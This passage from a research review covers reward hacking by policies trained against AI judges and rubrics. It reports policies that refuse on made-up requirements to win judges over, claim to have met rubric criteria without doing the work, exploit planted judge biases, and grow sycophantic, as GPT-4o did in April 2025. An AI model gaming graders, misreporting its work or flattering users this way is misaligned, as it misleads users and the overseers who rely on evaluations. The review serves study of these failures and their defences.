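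The strategy also worked on a judge that had no part in the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark on which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On its creative-writing prompts, the policy won 89.6% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which placed it above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It did less well on hard technical prompts, scoring 39.1% against a different baseline, o3-mini. The policies based on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did not reach the same level, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

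### Which part of the reasoning mattered

Reasoning before scoring did not by itself prevent exploitation. Liu and colleagues trained two more reasoning judges using only the reward for matching the reference judge's grades, without showing them its reasoning. Policies trained against these judges ended in the same kind of reward hacking as policies trained against non-reasoning judges. A Qwen3-4B reasoning judge with no extra training also gave its policies higher and higher scores, while their scores from the reference judge improved only a little.

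The length of the reasoning also mattered. Gpt-oss-120b can reason with low, medium or high effort, and the main experiment used high effort. Distilling each setting into an 8-billion-parameter judge produced three judges that wrote very different amounts. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement with the reference judge, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

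| Reasoning effort | Average length of reasoning (tokens) | Agreement with the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 | 85.99 |
| High | 982 | 89.34 |

Policies trained against the low-effort judge got high training scores sooner and showed more severe reward hacking. The medium-effort judge produced better policies, especially the one based on Qwen2.5, but on average they did not match those trained against the high-effort judge.

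A non-reasoning judge may be exploitable only because it lacks grading criteria. One experiment tested this by giving the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge a rubric for each prompt, written by gpt-oss-120b, both during the judge's training and while it scored the policy. The rubrics raised an untrained judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90 and a trained judge's from 87.82 to 89.72, but the policies still learned to hack the reward. The judge used each rubric to give one overall grade rather than checking the criteria one by one, so the result applies only to that use of rubrics.

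Liu and colleagues also tried judges that compare two answers. Each answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers in its group that it beat. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long as with single grades, so they used this method only with the Llama policy. The non-reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge on 90.0% of test pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8%. Training with the non-reasoning judge again led to reward hacking, while training with the reasoning judge led to a high score from the reference judge.

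The policy trained with the pairwise reasoning judge did even better on Arena-Hard, scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, second only to o3 on both. It too had learned to manipulate judges. For example, GPT-4.1 tended to treat requirements the policy had made up as the user's.

### Agreement on a fixed test set

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on 738 test examples.

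| Judge | Agreement | Reference score as the policy trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Fell |
| 8 billion, distilled reasoning | 89.34 | Kept rising |
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.82 | Fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning without distillation | 85.99 | Fell |
| 4 billion, distilled reasoning | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 4 billion, reasoning without distillation | 85.10 | Fell |

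The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking. The judge used to train the policy that scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts ranked fifth of six in agreement, almost level with a judge that led to reward hacking. The test answers were written by a variety of language models and came from the same collection as the judges' training data. They probably included few refusals based on invented rules, so the test could easily miss a judge's vulnerability to such refusals.

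### Did reasoning help?

By the study's own measure, judges that reason before scoring did resist exploitation. The aim was to train policies that gpt-oss-120b would rate highly, and distilled reasoning judges achieved this where much larger non-reasoning judges failed. If the reference judge is right, it is useful to have a small judge that passes on its preferences, even for answers unlike those the small judge learned from.

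The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, was wrong here, because it could give a 9 to a refusal that was useless to someone who had asked for an essay. Distillation may matter because a judge that learns to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning also learns its errors. A policy trained against that judge would then find answers that fool both, and the two scores would rise together. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it can't be complete, because the policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which nobody had trained the small judges to imitate.

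Both readings may be partly right. Reasoning may have blocked the easier exploits, so the policy needed hundreds more steps to find one that worked, and that exploit was good enough to fool stronger models too. The sudden rise after 700 to 1,000 steps fits this account, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the policies had discovered effective strategies by then.

The experiment had no human ratings as a standard, so it can't show how much the policies really improved. Some of the slow early rise in the reference score may have reflected real improvement. The policies were small, at 4 to 8 billion parameters. Both of the large judges they fooled date from 2025, and newer judges may be harder to fool. The test of different KL penalties covered only a non-reasoning judge. There appears to be no direct replication yet.

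### Contrary evidence from mathematics

Reasoning can also give a policy something to manipulate. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers, which are judges that compare a policy's answer to a maths problem with the known answer. It measured how often each verifier accepted 13 kinds of worthless answer, including meaningless text. Verifiers that reasoned first were usually easier to fool than xVerify, a family trained to give a verdict directly. General-Verifier, which reasons first, was among the most accurate on ordinary answers but accepted 22% of one kind of worthless answer, compared with 0.2% for the larger of two xVerify models.

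Huang and colleagues suggest that a worthless answer can steer the reasoning a verifier writes before its verdict, and that a verifier that gives its verdict directly avoids this because it writes no reasoning. They also think that training on a yes-or-no decision teaches a verifier to ignore irrelevant wording.

Huang and colleagues' training runs support the same conclusion. In the main runs, a program checked each answer first and a model reconsidered only those the program rejected. With the program alone, the policy averaged 55.0 on maths benchmarks. Adding an ordinary reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters raised this to 57.3, with no sign of reward hacking. They then fine-tuned that model to verify answers better. It became more accurate on the test set, but after about 450 training steps the policy began to exploit it, and performance eventually collapsed. When they used xVerify,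 the training score stayed within 0.004 of a reference score from GPT-4o throughout.

This evidence conflicts with the results of Liu and colleagues less than it seems to. Huang and colleagues compared different models with different training, so reasoning may not explain the difference they found, whereas Liu and colleagues built both kinds of judge from the same models. The tasks also differ. A verifier that is given the correct answer can check a response against it, but a condolence letter or an essay has no correct answer to check against.

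Liu and colleagues cite two other successes of reasoning judges. Deliberative alignment, a 2024 method by Guan and colleagues, used them in safety training. In work by Ma and colleagues, a reasoning judge did better than fixed rules on general reasoning tasks whose answers are hard to check automatically.

### Which weakness a policy finds

A policy may exploit only some of its judge's weaknesses. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple way to predict which weakness a policy will exploit first. If the policy writes N answers per training step, a fraction p of them use a given trick, and the judge accepts the trick with probability f, then the trick earns on average

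N × p × f

rewards per step. With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and works 60% of the time earns about three rewards. One that works 90% of the time but appears in only 0.1% of answers earns about 0.2, so the policy will probably learn the first trick sooner.

In 12 of Lyu and colleagues' 36 main training runs, a policy exploited its judge, and the trick with the highest product came first every time. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of the 12. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was worse than chance at predicting which tricks policies exploited. Lyu and colleagues also retested the two 1.5-billion-parameter verifiers from Huang and colleagues' experiment on hard problems. The more accurate one scored 0.979 on a test of accuracy and the other 0.933, but policies exploited the more accurate one in all three runs and the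 other in only one.

These experiments used a small policy that almost never produced the tricks by itself, so Lyu and colleagues first taught it to produce them at controlled rates. Without that preparation, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. Their method needs a list of tricks to measure, so it would probably have missed the strategy in Liu and colleagues' study, because nobody would have thought to list it before training.

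### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reasoning judge does give developers evidence that a bare score does not, because they can read its reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who froze during a presentation and receives two replies, one sympathetic and one clinical. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but the reason it gives is that the bullet points make the reply easier to read. A policy trained with this judge may learn to write bullet points.

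The table compares two judges that both write out reasons, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The first three rows show how often each judge picked the better answer, and the last three show how often its correct verdicts rested on poor reasons.

| Measure | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% |
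| Poor reasons on HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| Poor reasons on RewardBench 2 | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| Poor reasons on PPE-Preference | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each judge, and the training score rose steadily both times. The policy's results on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following kept improving under Qwen3-14B but collapsed under RRM-32B. The two judges were nearly equal in accuracy and both reasoned before scoring, so a developer couldn't have used either fact to tell which one was safe to train against. A developer might have been able to tell from the quality of their reasons, though a comparison of two judges can't rule out other differences between them as the cause.

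The measure of poor reasons may favor Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and also decided whether a judge's reasons matched them. When Lai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro as a judge, it had the lowest rate of poor reasons of any model. Longer thinking did not always improve a judge's reasons. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave better reasons in their thinking modes, but DeepSeek-V3.2 gave worse ones on all three benchmarks. A judge's stated reasons may also differ from what determined its verdict.

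One remedy is to train the judge on its reasons as well as its verdicts. Lai and colleagues rewarded a judge only when its verdict was correct and its reasons matched the reference. On HelpSteer3, the 14-billion-parameter judge gave poor reasons 29.2% of the time, compared with 46.9% for a judge rewarded for correct verdicts alone. Rewarding only verdicts had made the reasons worse than the original model's. Policies trained with the new judges also improved on several kinds of test.

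Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split explanations written by human annotators into separate reasons and measured how many of them a judge also identified. The best of 19 models found only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini found only about half as many of the human reasons as o3. Training a judge on reasons as well as verdicts, rather than on verdicts alone, raised the share it found from 25% to 37%.

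A policy trained against that judge improved by 7% on the creative-writing prompts in Arena-Hard-V2. Liu and colleagues' policy scored almost 90% on the same prompts by manipulating the benchmark's judge. The improvement may be real, but the benchmark ranked invented refusals near the top, so its scores can't establish that unless people also read the answers.

Debate is another possible remedy. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), two debaters trained from the same policy model argue before a weaker judge. The experiments measure reward hacking as a decline during training in how well the judge's verdicts match the correct ones, so they do not rely on a second judge's opinion of the answers.

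## Does scoring against separate written criteria resist exploitation?

Without a rubric, a judge's overall grade depends on its own criteria for a good answer. A rubric lists separate criteria in advance, so anyone can read and dispute them. Liu and colleagues found that rubrics did not protect non-reasoning judges from exploitation, but those judges still gave a single overall grade. In the standard method, the judge assesses each criterion separately and a fixed formula combines the results.

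### From verdicts to a total

When all the weights are positive, the earlier formula reduces to

score = weight of the criteria met / total weight

The example below adapts a rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reprints part of this rubric, which scores answers to a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature. The example lowers the second criterion's weight from 9 to 6 so that two of the answers tie.

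| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the pH of pure water changes with temperature and is not always 7 | 10 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Mentions that water absorbs heat when it splits into ions | 6 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Notes that a pH value should come with the temperature of the measurement | 4 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Score | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

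Answer A is correct but lacks detail. Answer B explains the chemistry but wrongly states that pure water always has a pH of 7. The two answers get the same total score even though they fail in different ways, as with the ibuprofen rubric.

Answer C meets every criterion and adds that hot water is therefore acidic. This is also false, because pure water stays neutral when heating lowers its pH below 7. No criterion covers the mistake, so even a perfect judge would have to give C full marks. A careless judge could also wrongly credit B with the first criterion because B discusses pH and temperature at length. A better judge can avoid misapplying a criterion to B but can't make up for the criterion missing in C's case.

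Rubrics that penalize faults also need a rule for negative weights. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a rule that gives credit for each fault avoided, so a blank reply scores 0.2 under the earlier ibuprofen rubric, which has weights of 5, 3 and −2. Wang and colleagues subtract points for each fault committed and divide by the positive points alone, so the blank reply scores 0 and a reply that only names a dose scores −0.25. For any one rubric, the two rules' scores differ only by a shift and a scale. GRPO removes both, so the choice of rule changes the published scores but not the training.

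### Credits that a stronger panel rejects

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, designed their experiments to distinguish misapplied criteria from incomplete ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each domain had one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b. The panel of three frontier models described earlier supplied the reference score.

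Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts. At each of these checkpoints, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. Their *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. They regard the rate as a lower bound because a credit doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel member approves it.

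| Domain and training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 4.8% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science, gpt-oss-120b | 92.1% | 5.5% | Stayed at 19–28% |

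The strong judge wrongly credited only about one in twenty of all criteria, including the many that an answer plainly fails. Of the credits the policy had just gained, however, up to about a quarter were undeserved.

Training with the weak judge improved the policy for a while. On medical prompts, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by the middle of training and then slipped to 0.36, while the training score kept rising. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed near that level. The exploitation rate under the weak judge still climbed by about 25 percentage points in larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

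Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, sampled ten answers per prompt, and measured how much less probable the same answers became without the rubric. If training teaches the policy to do what the rubric requires, this difference should shrink. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, so a developer could use it to decide roughly when to stop training.

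In the same test, the panel gave the untrained policy's answers 0.75 when the policy could read the medical criteria. That was about twice the best score achieved by training with the weak judge without showing the policy the criteria.

### How judges misapply a criterion

For each of the 53,447 undeserved credits in the four runs, GPT-5.4 compared the training judge's explanation with the panel's and wrote one sentence on what had gone wrong. A smaller model sorted the sentences into types, which fell into three groups of similar size.

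In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion, although the grading instructions explicitly required it to meet every part. For example, an answer might list three symptoms when the criterion also required an explanation of each. In 34.6% of cases, the judge credited something the answer only implied, such as the reason behind a recommendation to see a doctor. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge gave credit for mentioning the topic or a related idea when the answer didn't make the exact claim. One medical criterion, for instance, requires a statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and a judge making this error might accept any remark about blood changes in pregnancy.

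The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic limits of checking rubrics rather than weaknesses specific to one model. Since language models wrote and sorted all the descriptions, some of that uniformity could come from the sorting.

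### Claiming to have answered

A policy can also get credit for meeting a criterion by stating in its answer that it has met it. Wang and colleagues (October 2026) compared ways to prepare a policy for rubric-based training. In their baseline, they gave a larger model each rubric and instructed it to write example answers that would maximize the score. They trained the policy to imitate these answers, then applied reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

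The task in one science prompt was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the baseline policy replied that its answer included the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The answer contained no derivation, but the judge gave it full marks. A policy trained with the researchers' method wrote out explicit formulas and scored 0.648.

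To measure how common this was, they searched 4,096 of the baseline's answers for phrases claiming correctness or compliance and found them in 3,082. The same Qwen3-32B then regraded those answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion. A final check removed credit where the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely called for an answer.

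| Stage of grading | Average score, all 4,096 answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.8297 |
| After regrading | 0.4224 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.4040 |

The unflagged answers kept their original scores, so the flagged ones lost an average of about 0.54 in the regrading. The same model graded the answers both times. It could distinguish answers that gave a derivation from those that only claimed to, but its original scores did not reflect the difference, and the policy was trained on those scores.

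The original rubric scores had also stopped guiding the policy on 41.2% of prompts. All eight answers to each of these prompts received full marks, so GRPO had no score differences to learn from.

For the researchers' own method, the average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. But the judge regraded only the 1.7% of that policy's answers that the phrase search flagged, so the small drop doesn't rule out that the new instructions were simply harsher. The examples are stronger evidence of exploitation. In another baseline run, where the larger model had no instruction to maximize the score, the policy learned to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives need no defragmentation, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, but did neither itself. The judge gave this answer 30 out of 30 points. At the end of that run, regrading lowered the average from 0.677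 to 0.362.

### Biases planted on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when a policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (June 2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting the biases themselves. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against its rubric, without the planted bias. A second copy added a bonus of 0.5 when it detected one irrelevant feature. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the sum of the score and any bonus.

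They tried four features on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine. In six of the eight combinations, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the clean score levelled off or fell. The table gives the step at which this began. The last column gives the odds of seeing the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of seeing it in an unsuccessful one, measured over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation.

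| Prompts | Feature that earned the bonus | Start of exploitation (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | A set format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The bonus was the same size in all six runs, so it can't explain the differences in timing. The features the policy adopted early were ones that already appeared in good answers, probably because ordinary training was reinforcing them. Self-praise appeared more often in bad answers at first, and the policy took hundreds of steps longer to exploit it. Six runs is a small sample, but the pattern also held when the researchers varied the bonus between 0.3 and 1. This pattern suggests that a short trial run can make a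 judge look safer than it is.

Exploitation usually spread fast once it started. The exception was the set format, which Qwen3-4B could produce on request only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Training with a bonus for self-praise did damage that showed up on some tests but not others. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the policy trained with the bonus scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained without it and 31.7 for the untrained model. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the policy trained with the bonus scored 10.5 and the one trained without it scored 8.5.

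Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs and looks for where exploitation starts. It sees prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the bonus. It found exploitation in all six runs by comparing early and late answers, and its estimates of the starting step were on average two steps outside the reference range. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed exploitation in three of the six runs. Because every run contained exploitation, the test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias, whereas a real judge has many.

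### Changing the criteria at every step

A fixed rubric gives the policy a stable target. Many machine-written rubrics share generic criteria such as "well-organized", and a policy that learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary can earn that credit on every prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) tests removing a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to a prompt are scored against the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The judge still checks every criterion in one call, so dropout requires no extra judging.

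Randomly dropping criteria should make tricks that depend on one criterion a noisier signal for the policy than broad improvement. Suppose one answer beats the rest of its group by 6 points on a single criterion, and another beats the rest by 1 point on each of six criteria. Both lead by 6 under the full rubric, and by 3 on average if each criterion has an even chance of being dropped. But the first answer's lead is always either 6 or 0, while the second's is between 2 and 4 about 78% of the time. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

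They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, both graded the policy's answers on separate benchmarks. The table gives Claude's scores for the largest policy.

| Share of criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
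|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On science prompts, even the policy trained with half the criteria missing fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could stop ordinary training at its peak would get a better policy than one who used dropout and trained to the end. But finding the peak requires a trusted reference score, which dropout does not need. Results for the smaller policies were less regular, and each setting had only one run.

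Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because, if each of two has an even chance of being dropped, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raises this to half, and doing so improved Claude's scores in both domains at every model size. Removing 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered the task.

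The study also tested an existing method that does the opposite, giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. Late in training, this method scored 27.0 on the medical benchmark, below the 28.2 of ordinary training. The criteria on which answers differ most may be the ones the policy is learning to exploit.

### When the criteria leave something out

Randomly removing criteria can spread the pressure across a rubric, but it can't supply a missing criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for missing criteria by asking the panel to compare the original model with the policy trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the medical rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% without them. The same three models graded both times, so a difference in grader ability can't explain the reversal. The table shows their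 average ratings without rubrics, on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The contents of the rubrics may explain this. A language model classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, and 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer includes is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. During training, the share of content criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its results on the avoidance criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers nearly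 tripled in length and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

However, the graders without rubrics had instructions to rate conciseness, among other qualities, and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. This partly builds in a preference for the original model's shorter answers. No people rated the answers, and the link between the rubrics' contents and the decline is a correlation. Retraining with more weight on errors would directly test whether the link is causal.

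HealthBench provides indirect support. Its physicians put 22.5% of the weight on avoiding faults, and on its prompts the verdicts with and without rubrics agreed 58.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% on the machine-written rubrics. It also shows that a second rubric is a poor check on the first, because two rubrics that reward coverage can both give a bloated answer a higher score. The trained policy's HealthBench score rose, yet without rubrics the panel rated its answers to HealthBench prompts slightly lower overall than the original model's.

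Compared with training under the weak judge, training under the strong judge still roughly halved the drop in overall rating in medicine and cut it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. Even in science, though, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons without rubrics.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Rubric writers can find missing criteria by looking for bad answers that score well before a policy learns to produce them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name of the capital gives it full marks. In the paper's second example, a criterion requires a definition of convergence without stating the correct one, so a wrong definition passes. Vague criteria like this make the two causes of error harder to tell apart, because the judge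 has to guess what the rubric's author meant.

Their method uses one language model in several roles. As attacker, it writes an answer meant to meet every criterion despite a serious flaw. If the answer gets full marks and the model, acting as quality judge, confirms the flaw, the model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the flawed answer now loses marks and the model, as reviewer, finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

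The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences. The repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. A version that built test answers without trying to exploit the rubric reached 72.8%, so the attempts to exploit it seem to matter. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

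Earlier experiments with reasoning judges showed that accuracy on fixed pairs is weak evidence of safety under optimization. The attacks also cover only the flaws that this one model can propose and recognize. Reinforcement learning can search much longer, and it can exploit a flaw without any model recognizing it first.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The same arithmetic applies when a developer adds up several reward signals instead of several criteria. The best-documented case from a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The rollout finished on 25 April 2025, and users soon found the model sycophantic. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

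OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on a set of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

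This can happen even if the primary signal's own scores don't change, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user describes a reckless business plan, and the policy writes one candid reply and one flattering one.

| Reply | Primary signal | User feedback | Total, feedback weighted 20% | Total, feedback weighted 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

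The primary signal favours candour in both cases, but once the weight on feedback passes about 29%, the total favours flattery. This can happen even if both signals are accurate and one of them opposes flattery, because the fault is in their relative weights.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish the weights or an experiment that removed the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from user feedback. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company emphasized feedback and conceded that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

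The checks before release had much the same gap as the training. Standard evaluations looked good, and a small user trial suggested that people liked the new model, as one would expect of a model trained partly to be liked. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the numbers were positive. The company later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good.

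## Can training use more than the score?

A policy can't learn from anything that a judge detects but leaves out of its score. To give the policy more of this information, developers could use the judge's activations in training, reward several qualities separately, train on written criticism, or lower scores when the judge's uncertainty is high.

### Adjusting scores with activations

Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, use a reward model's activations to adjust its scores before they reach the policy. When the reward model scores one of GRPO's groups of answers, the software also saves h, the vector that enters the reward head, for each answer. The similarity of answers i and j is

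K_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²)

This equals 1 when the two vectors are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ is the median distance between the vectors in the group.

The adjusted scores r̃ should stay close to the original scores r, but similar answers should also have similar scores. A constant λ sets the balance between these aims, and the best compromise is

r̃ = (I + λL)⁻¹r

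Here I is the identity matrix, and L has one row and one column per answer. Each diagonal entry of L is an answer's total similarity to the others, and each off-diagonal entry is the negative of the similarity between two answers.

Suppose answers A, B and C score 2, 0 and 0, only A and B are similar, their similarity is 0.5, and λ is 1. C has no neighbours, so it keeps its score of 0. The other two adjusted scores satisfy

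1.5a − 0.5b = 2
−0.5a + 1.5b = 0

which gives a = 1.5 and b = 0.5.

| Answer | Original score | Advantage | Adjusted score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.41 | 1.5 | 1.34 |
| B | 0 | −0.71 | 0.5 | −0.27 |
| C | 0 | −0.71 | 0 | −1.07 |

The reward model gave B and C the same score. After the adjustment, training discourages C much more than B, because B resembles an answer that scored well.

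The largest gains came from adding this adjustment to GRPO for Qwen2.5-7B. The model's win rate rose by 6.3 points on Arena-Hard (from 51.5% to 57.8%) and 8.27 points on AlpacaEval (from 35.94% to 44.21%), or 6.59 points on AlpacaEval's length-controlled measure. For Llama-3-8B, the ordinary AlpacaEval win rate rose by only 0.5 points and the length-controlled one by 2.71.

Li and colleagues also varied the source of the similarities. When they shuffled the activations among the answers, results fell below ordinary GRPO on every benchmark. Using the policy's activations instead produced part of the gain, and similarities computed from the scores alone produced almost none. These comparisons are good evidence that the reward model's activations contributed useful information, which fits the earlier results from probes.

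Another control moved every score part of the way towards the group's average. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels this change, so it should have made no difference. Yet AlpacaEval win rates in these runs ranged from 33.98% to 36.12%. Either the training omitted the division, as one of the paper's formulas does, or chance alone can move the result by about two points. Qwen's gains are well above two points, but Llama gained only half a point.

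The adjustment reversed the order of only 6.25% of answer pairs, so it mainly changes how far apart the scores are. It can correct an isolated error when the answer's neighbours have more accurate scores, but not an error that the neighbours share. If three similar answers use the same trick and each scores 3, averaging their scores leaves all three at 3.

It also depends on what the activations distinguish. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to make a table of running totals for the numbers 1 to 5. One answer wrongly puts 15 in every row and scores 1.400. Its nearest neighbour gives the correct totals and scores 1.322. Their similarity is 0.903, and the adjustment lowers the wrong answer's score only to 1.361.

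The adjusted version led on Arena-Hard at every checkpoint the paper reports, spaced 10,000 steps apart. The paper does not compare the training score with a separate reference score or test for exploitation. Language models also grade all three of its benchmarks, and a policy can fool such graders, as the one that invented rules did. Training also optimizes any internal signal used as a reward, so the policy can learn to write answers whose activations resemble those of high-scoring ones.

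### Several heads and several rewards

A reward model can have more than one head. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two on the same two-billion-parameter network. One learned an overall score from comparisons, while the other learned from rated answers to give separate scores for attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Both heads used the same activations, so training either one changed the other's input.

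They then optimized policies on prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data and used a larger reward model for the reference score. The overall head alone did about as well as an average of both heads, and both versions beat the conventional reward models in the test. The attribute ratings apparently helped by improving the activations behind the overall score, so the policy benefited from them even though it still received one number.

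Combining two separately trained reward models was less reliable, and in best-of-n sampling it did worse than an ordinary single-score model. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the attribute model was trained on far less data. They also prove that, under certain conditions, an answer's average attribute score is at least c times its overall score minus a constant ε. This guarantee is useful only if ε is small, and an answer with a good average can still score very low on one attribute.

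Developers can also keep the qualities separate during training. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) tests a version of DPO that has a separate head for each value. It compares this version with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, applied to an equal-weight sum.

| Training | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
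|---|---|---|---|
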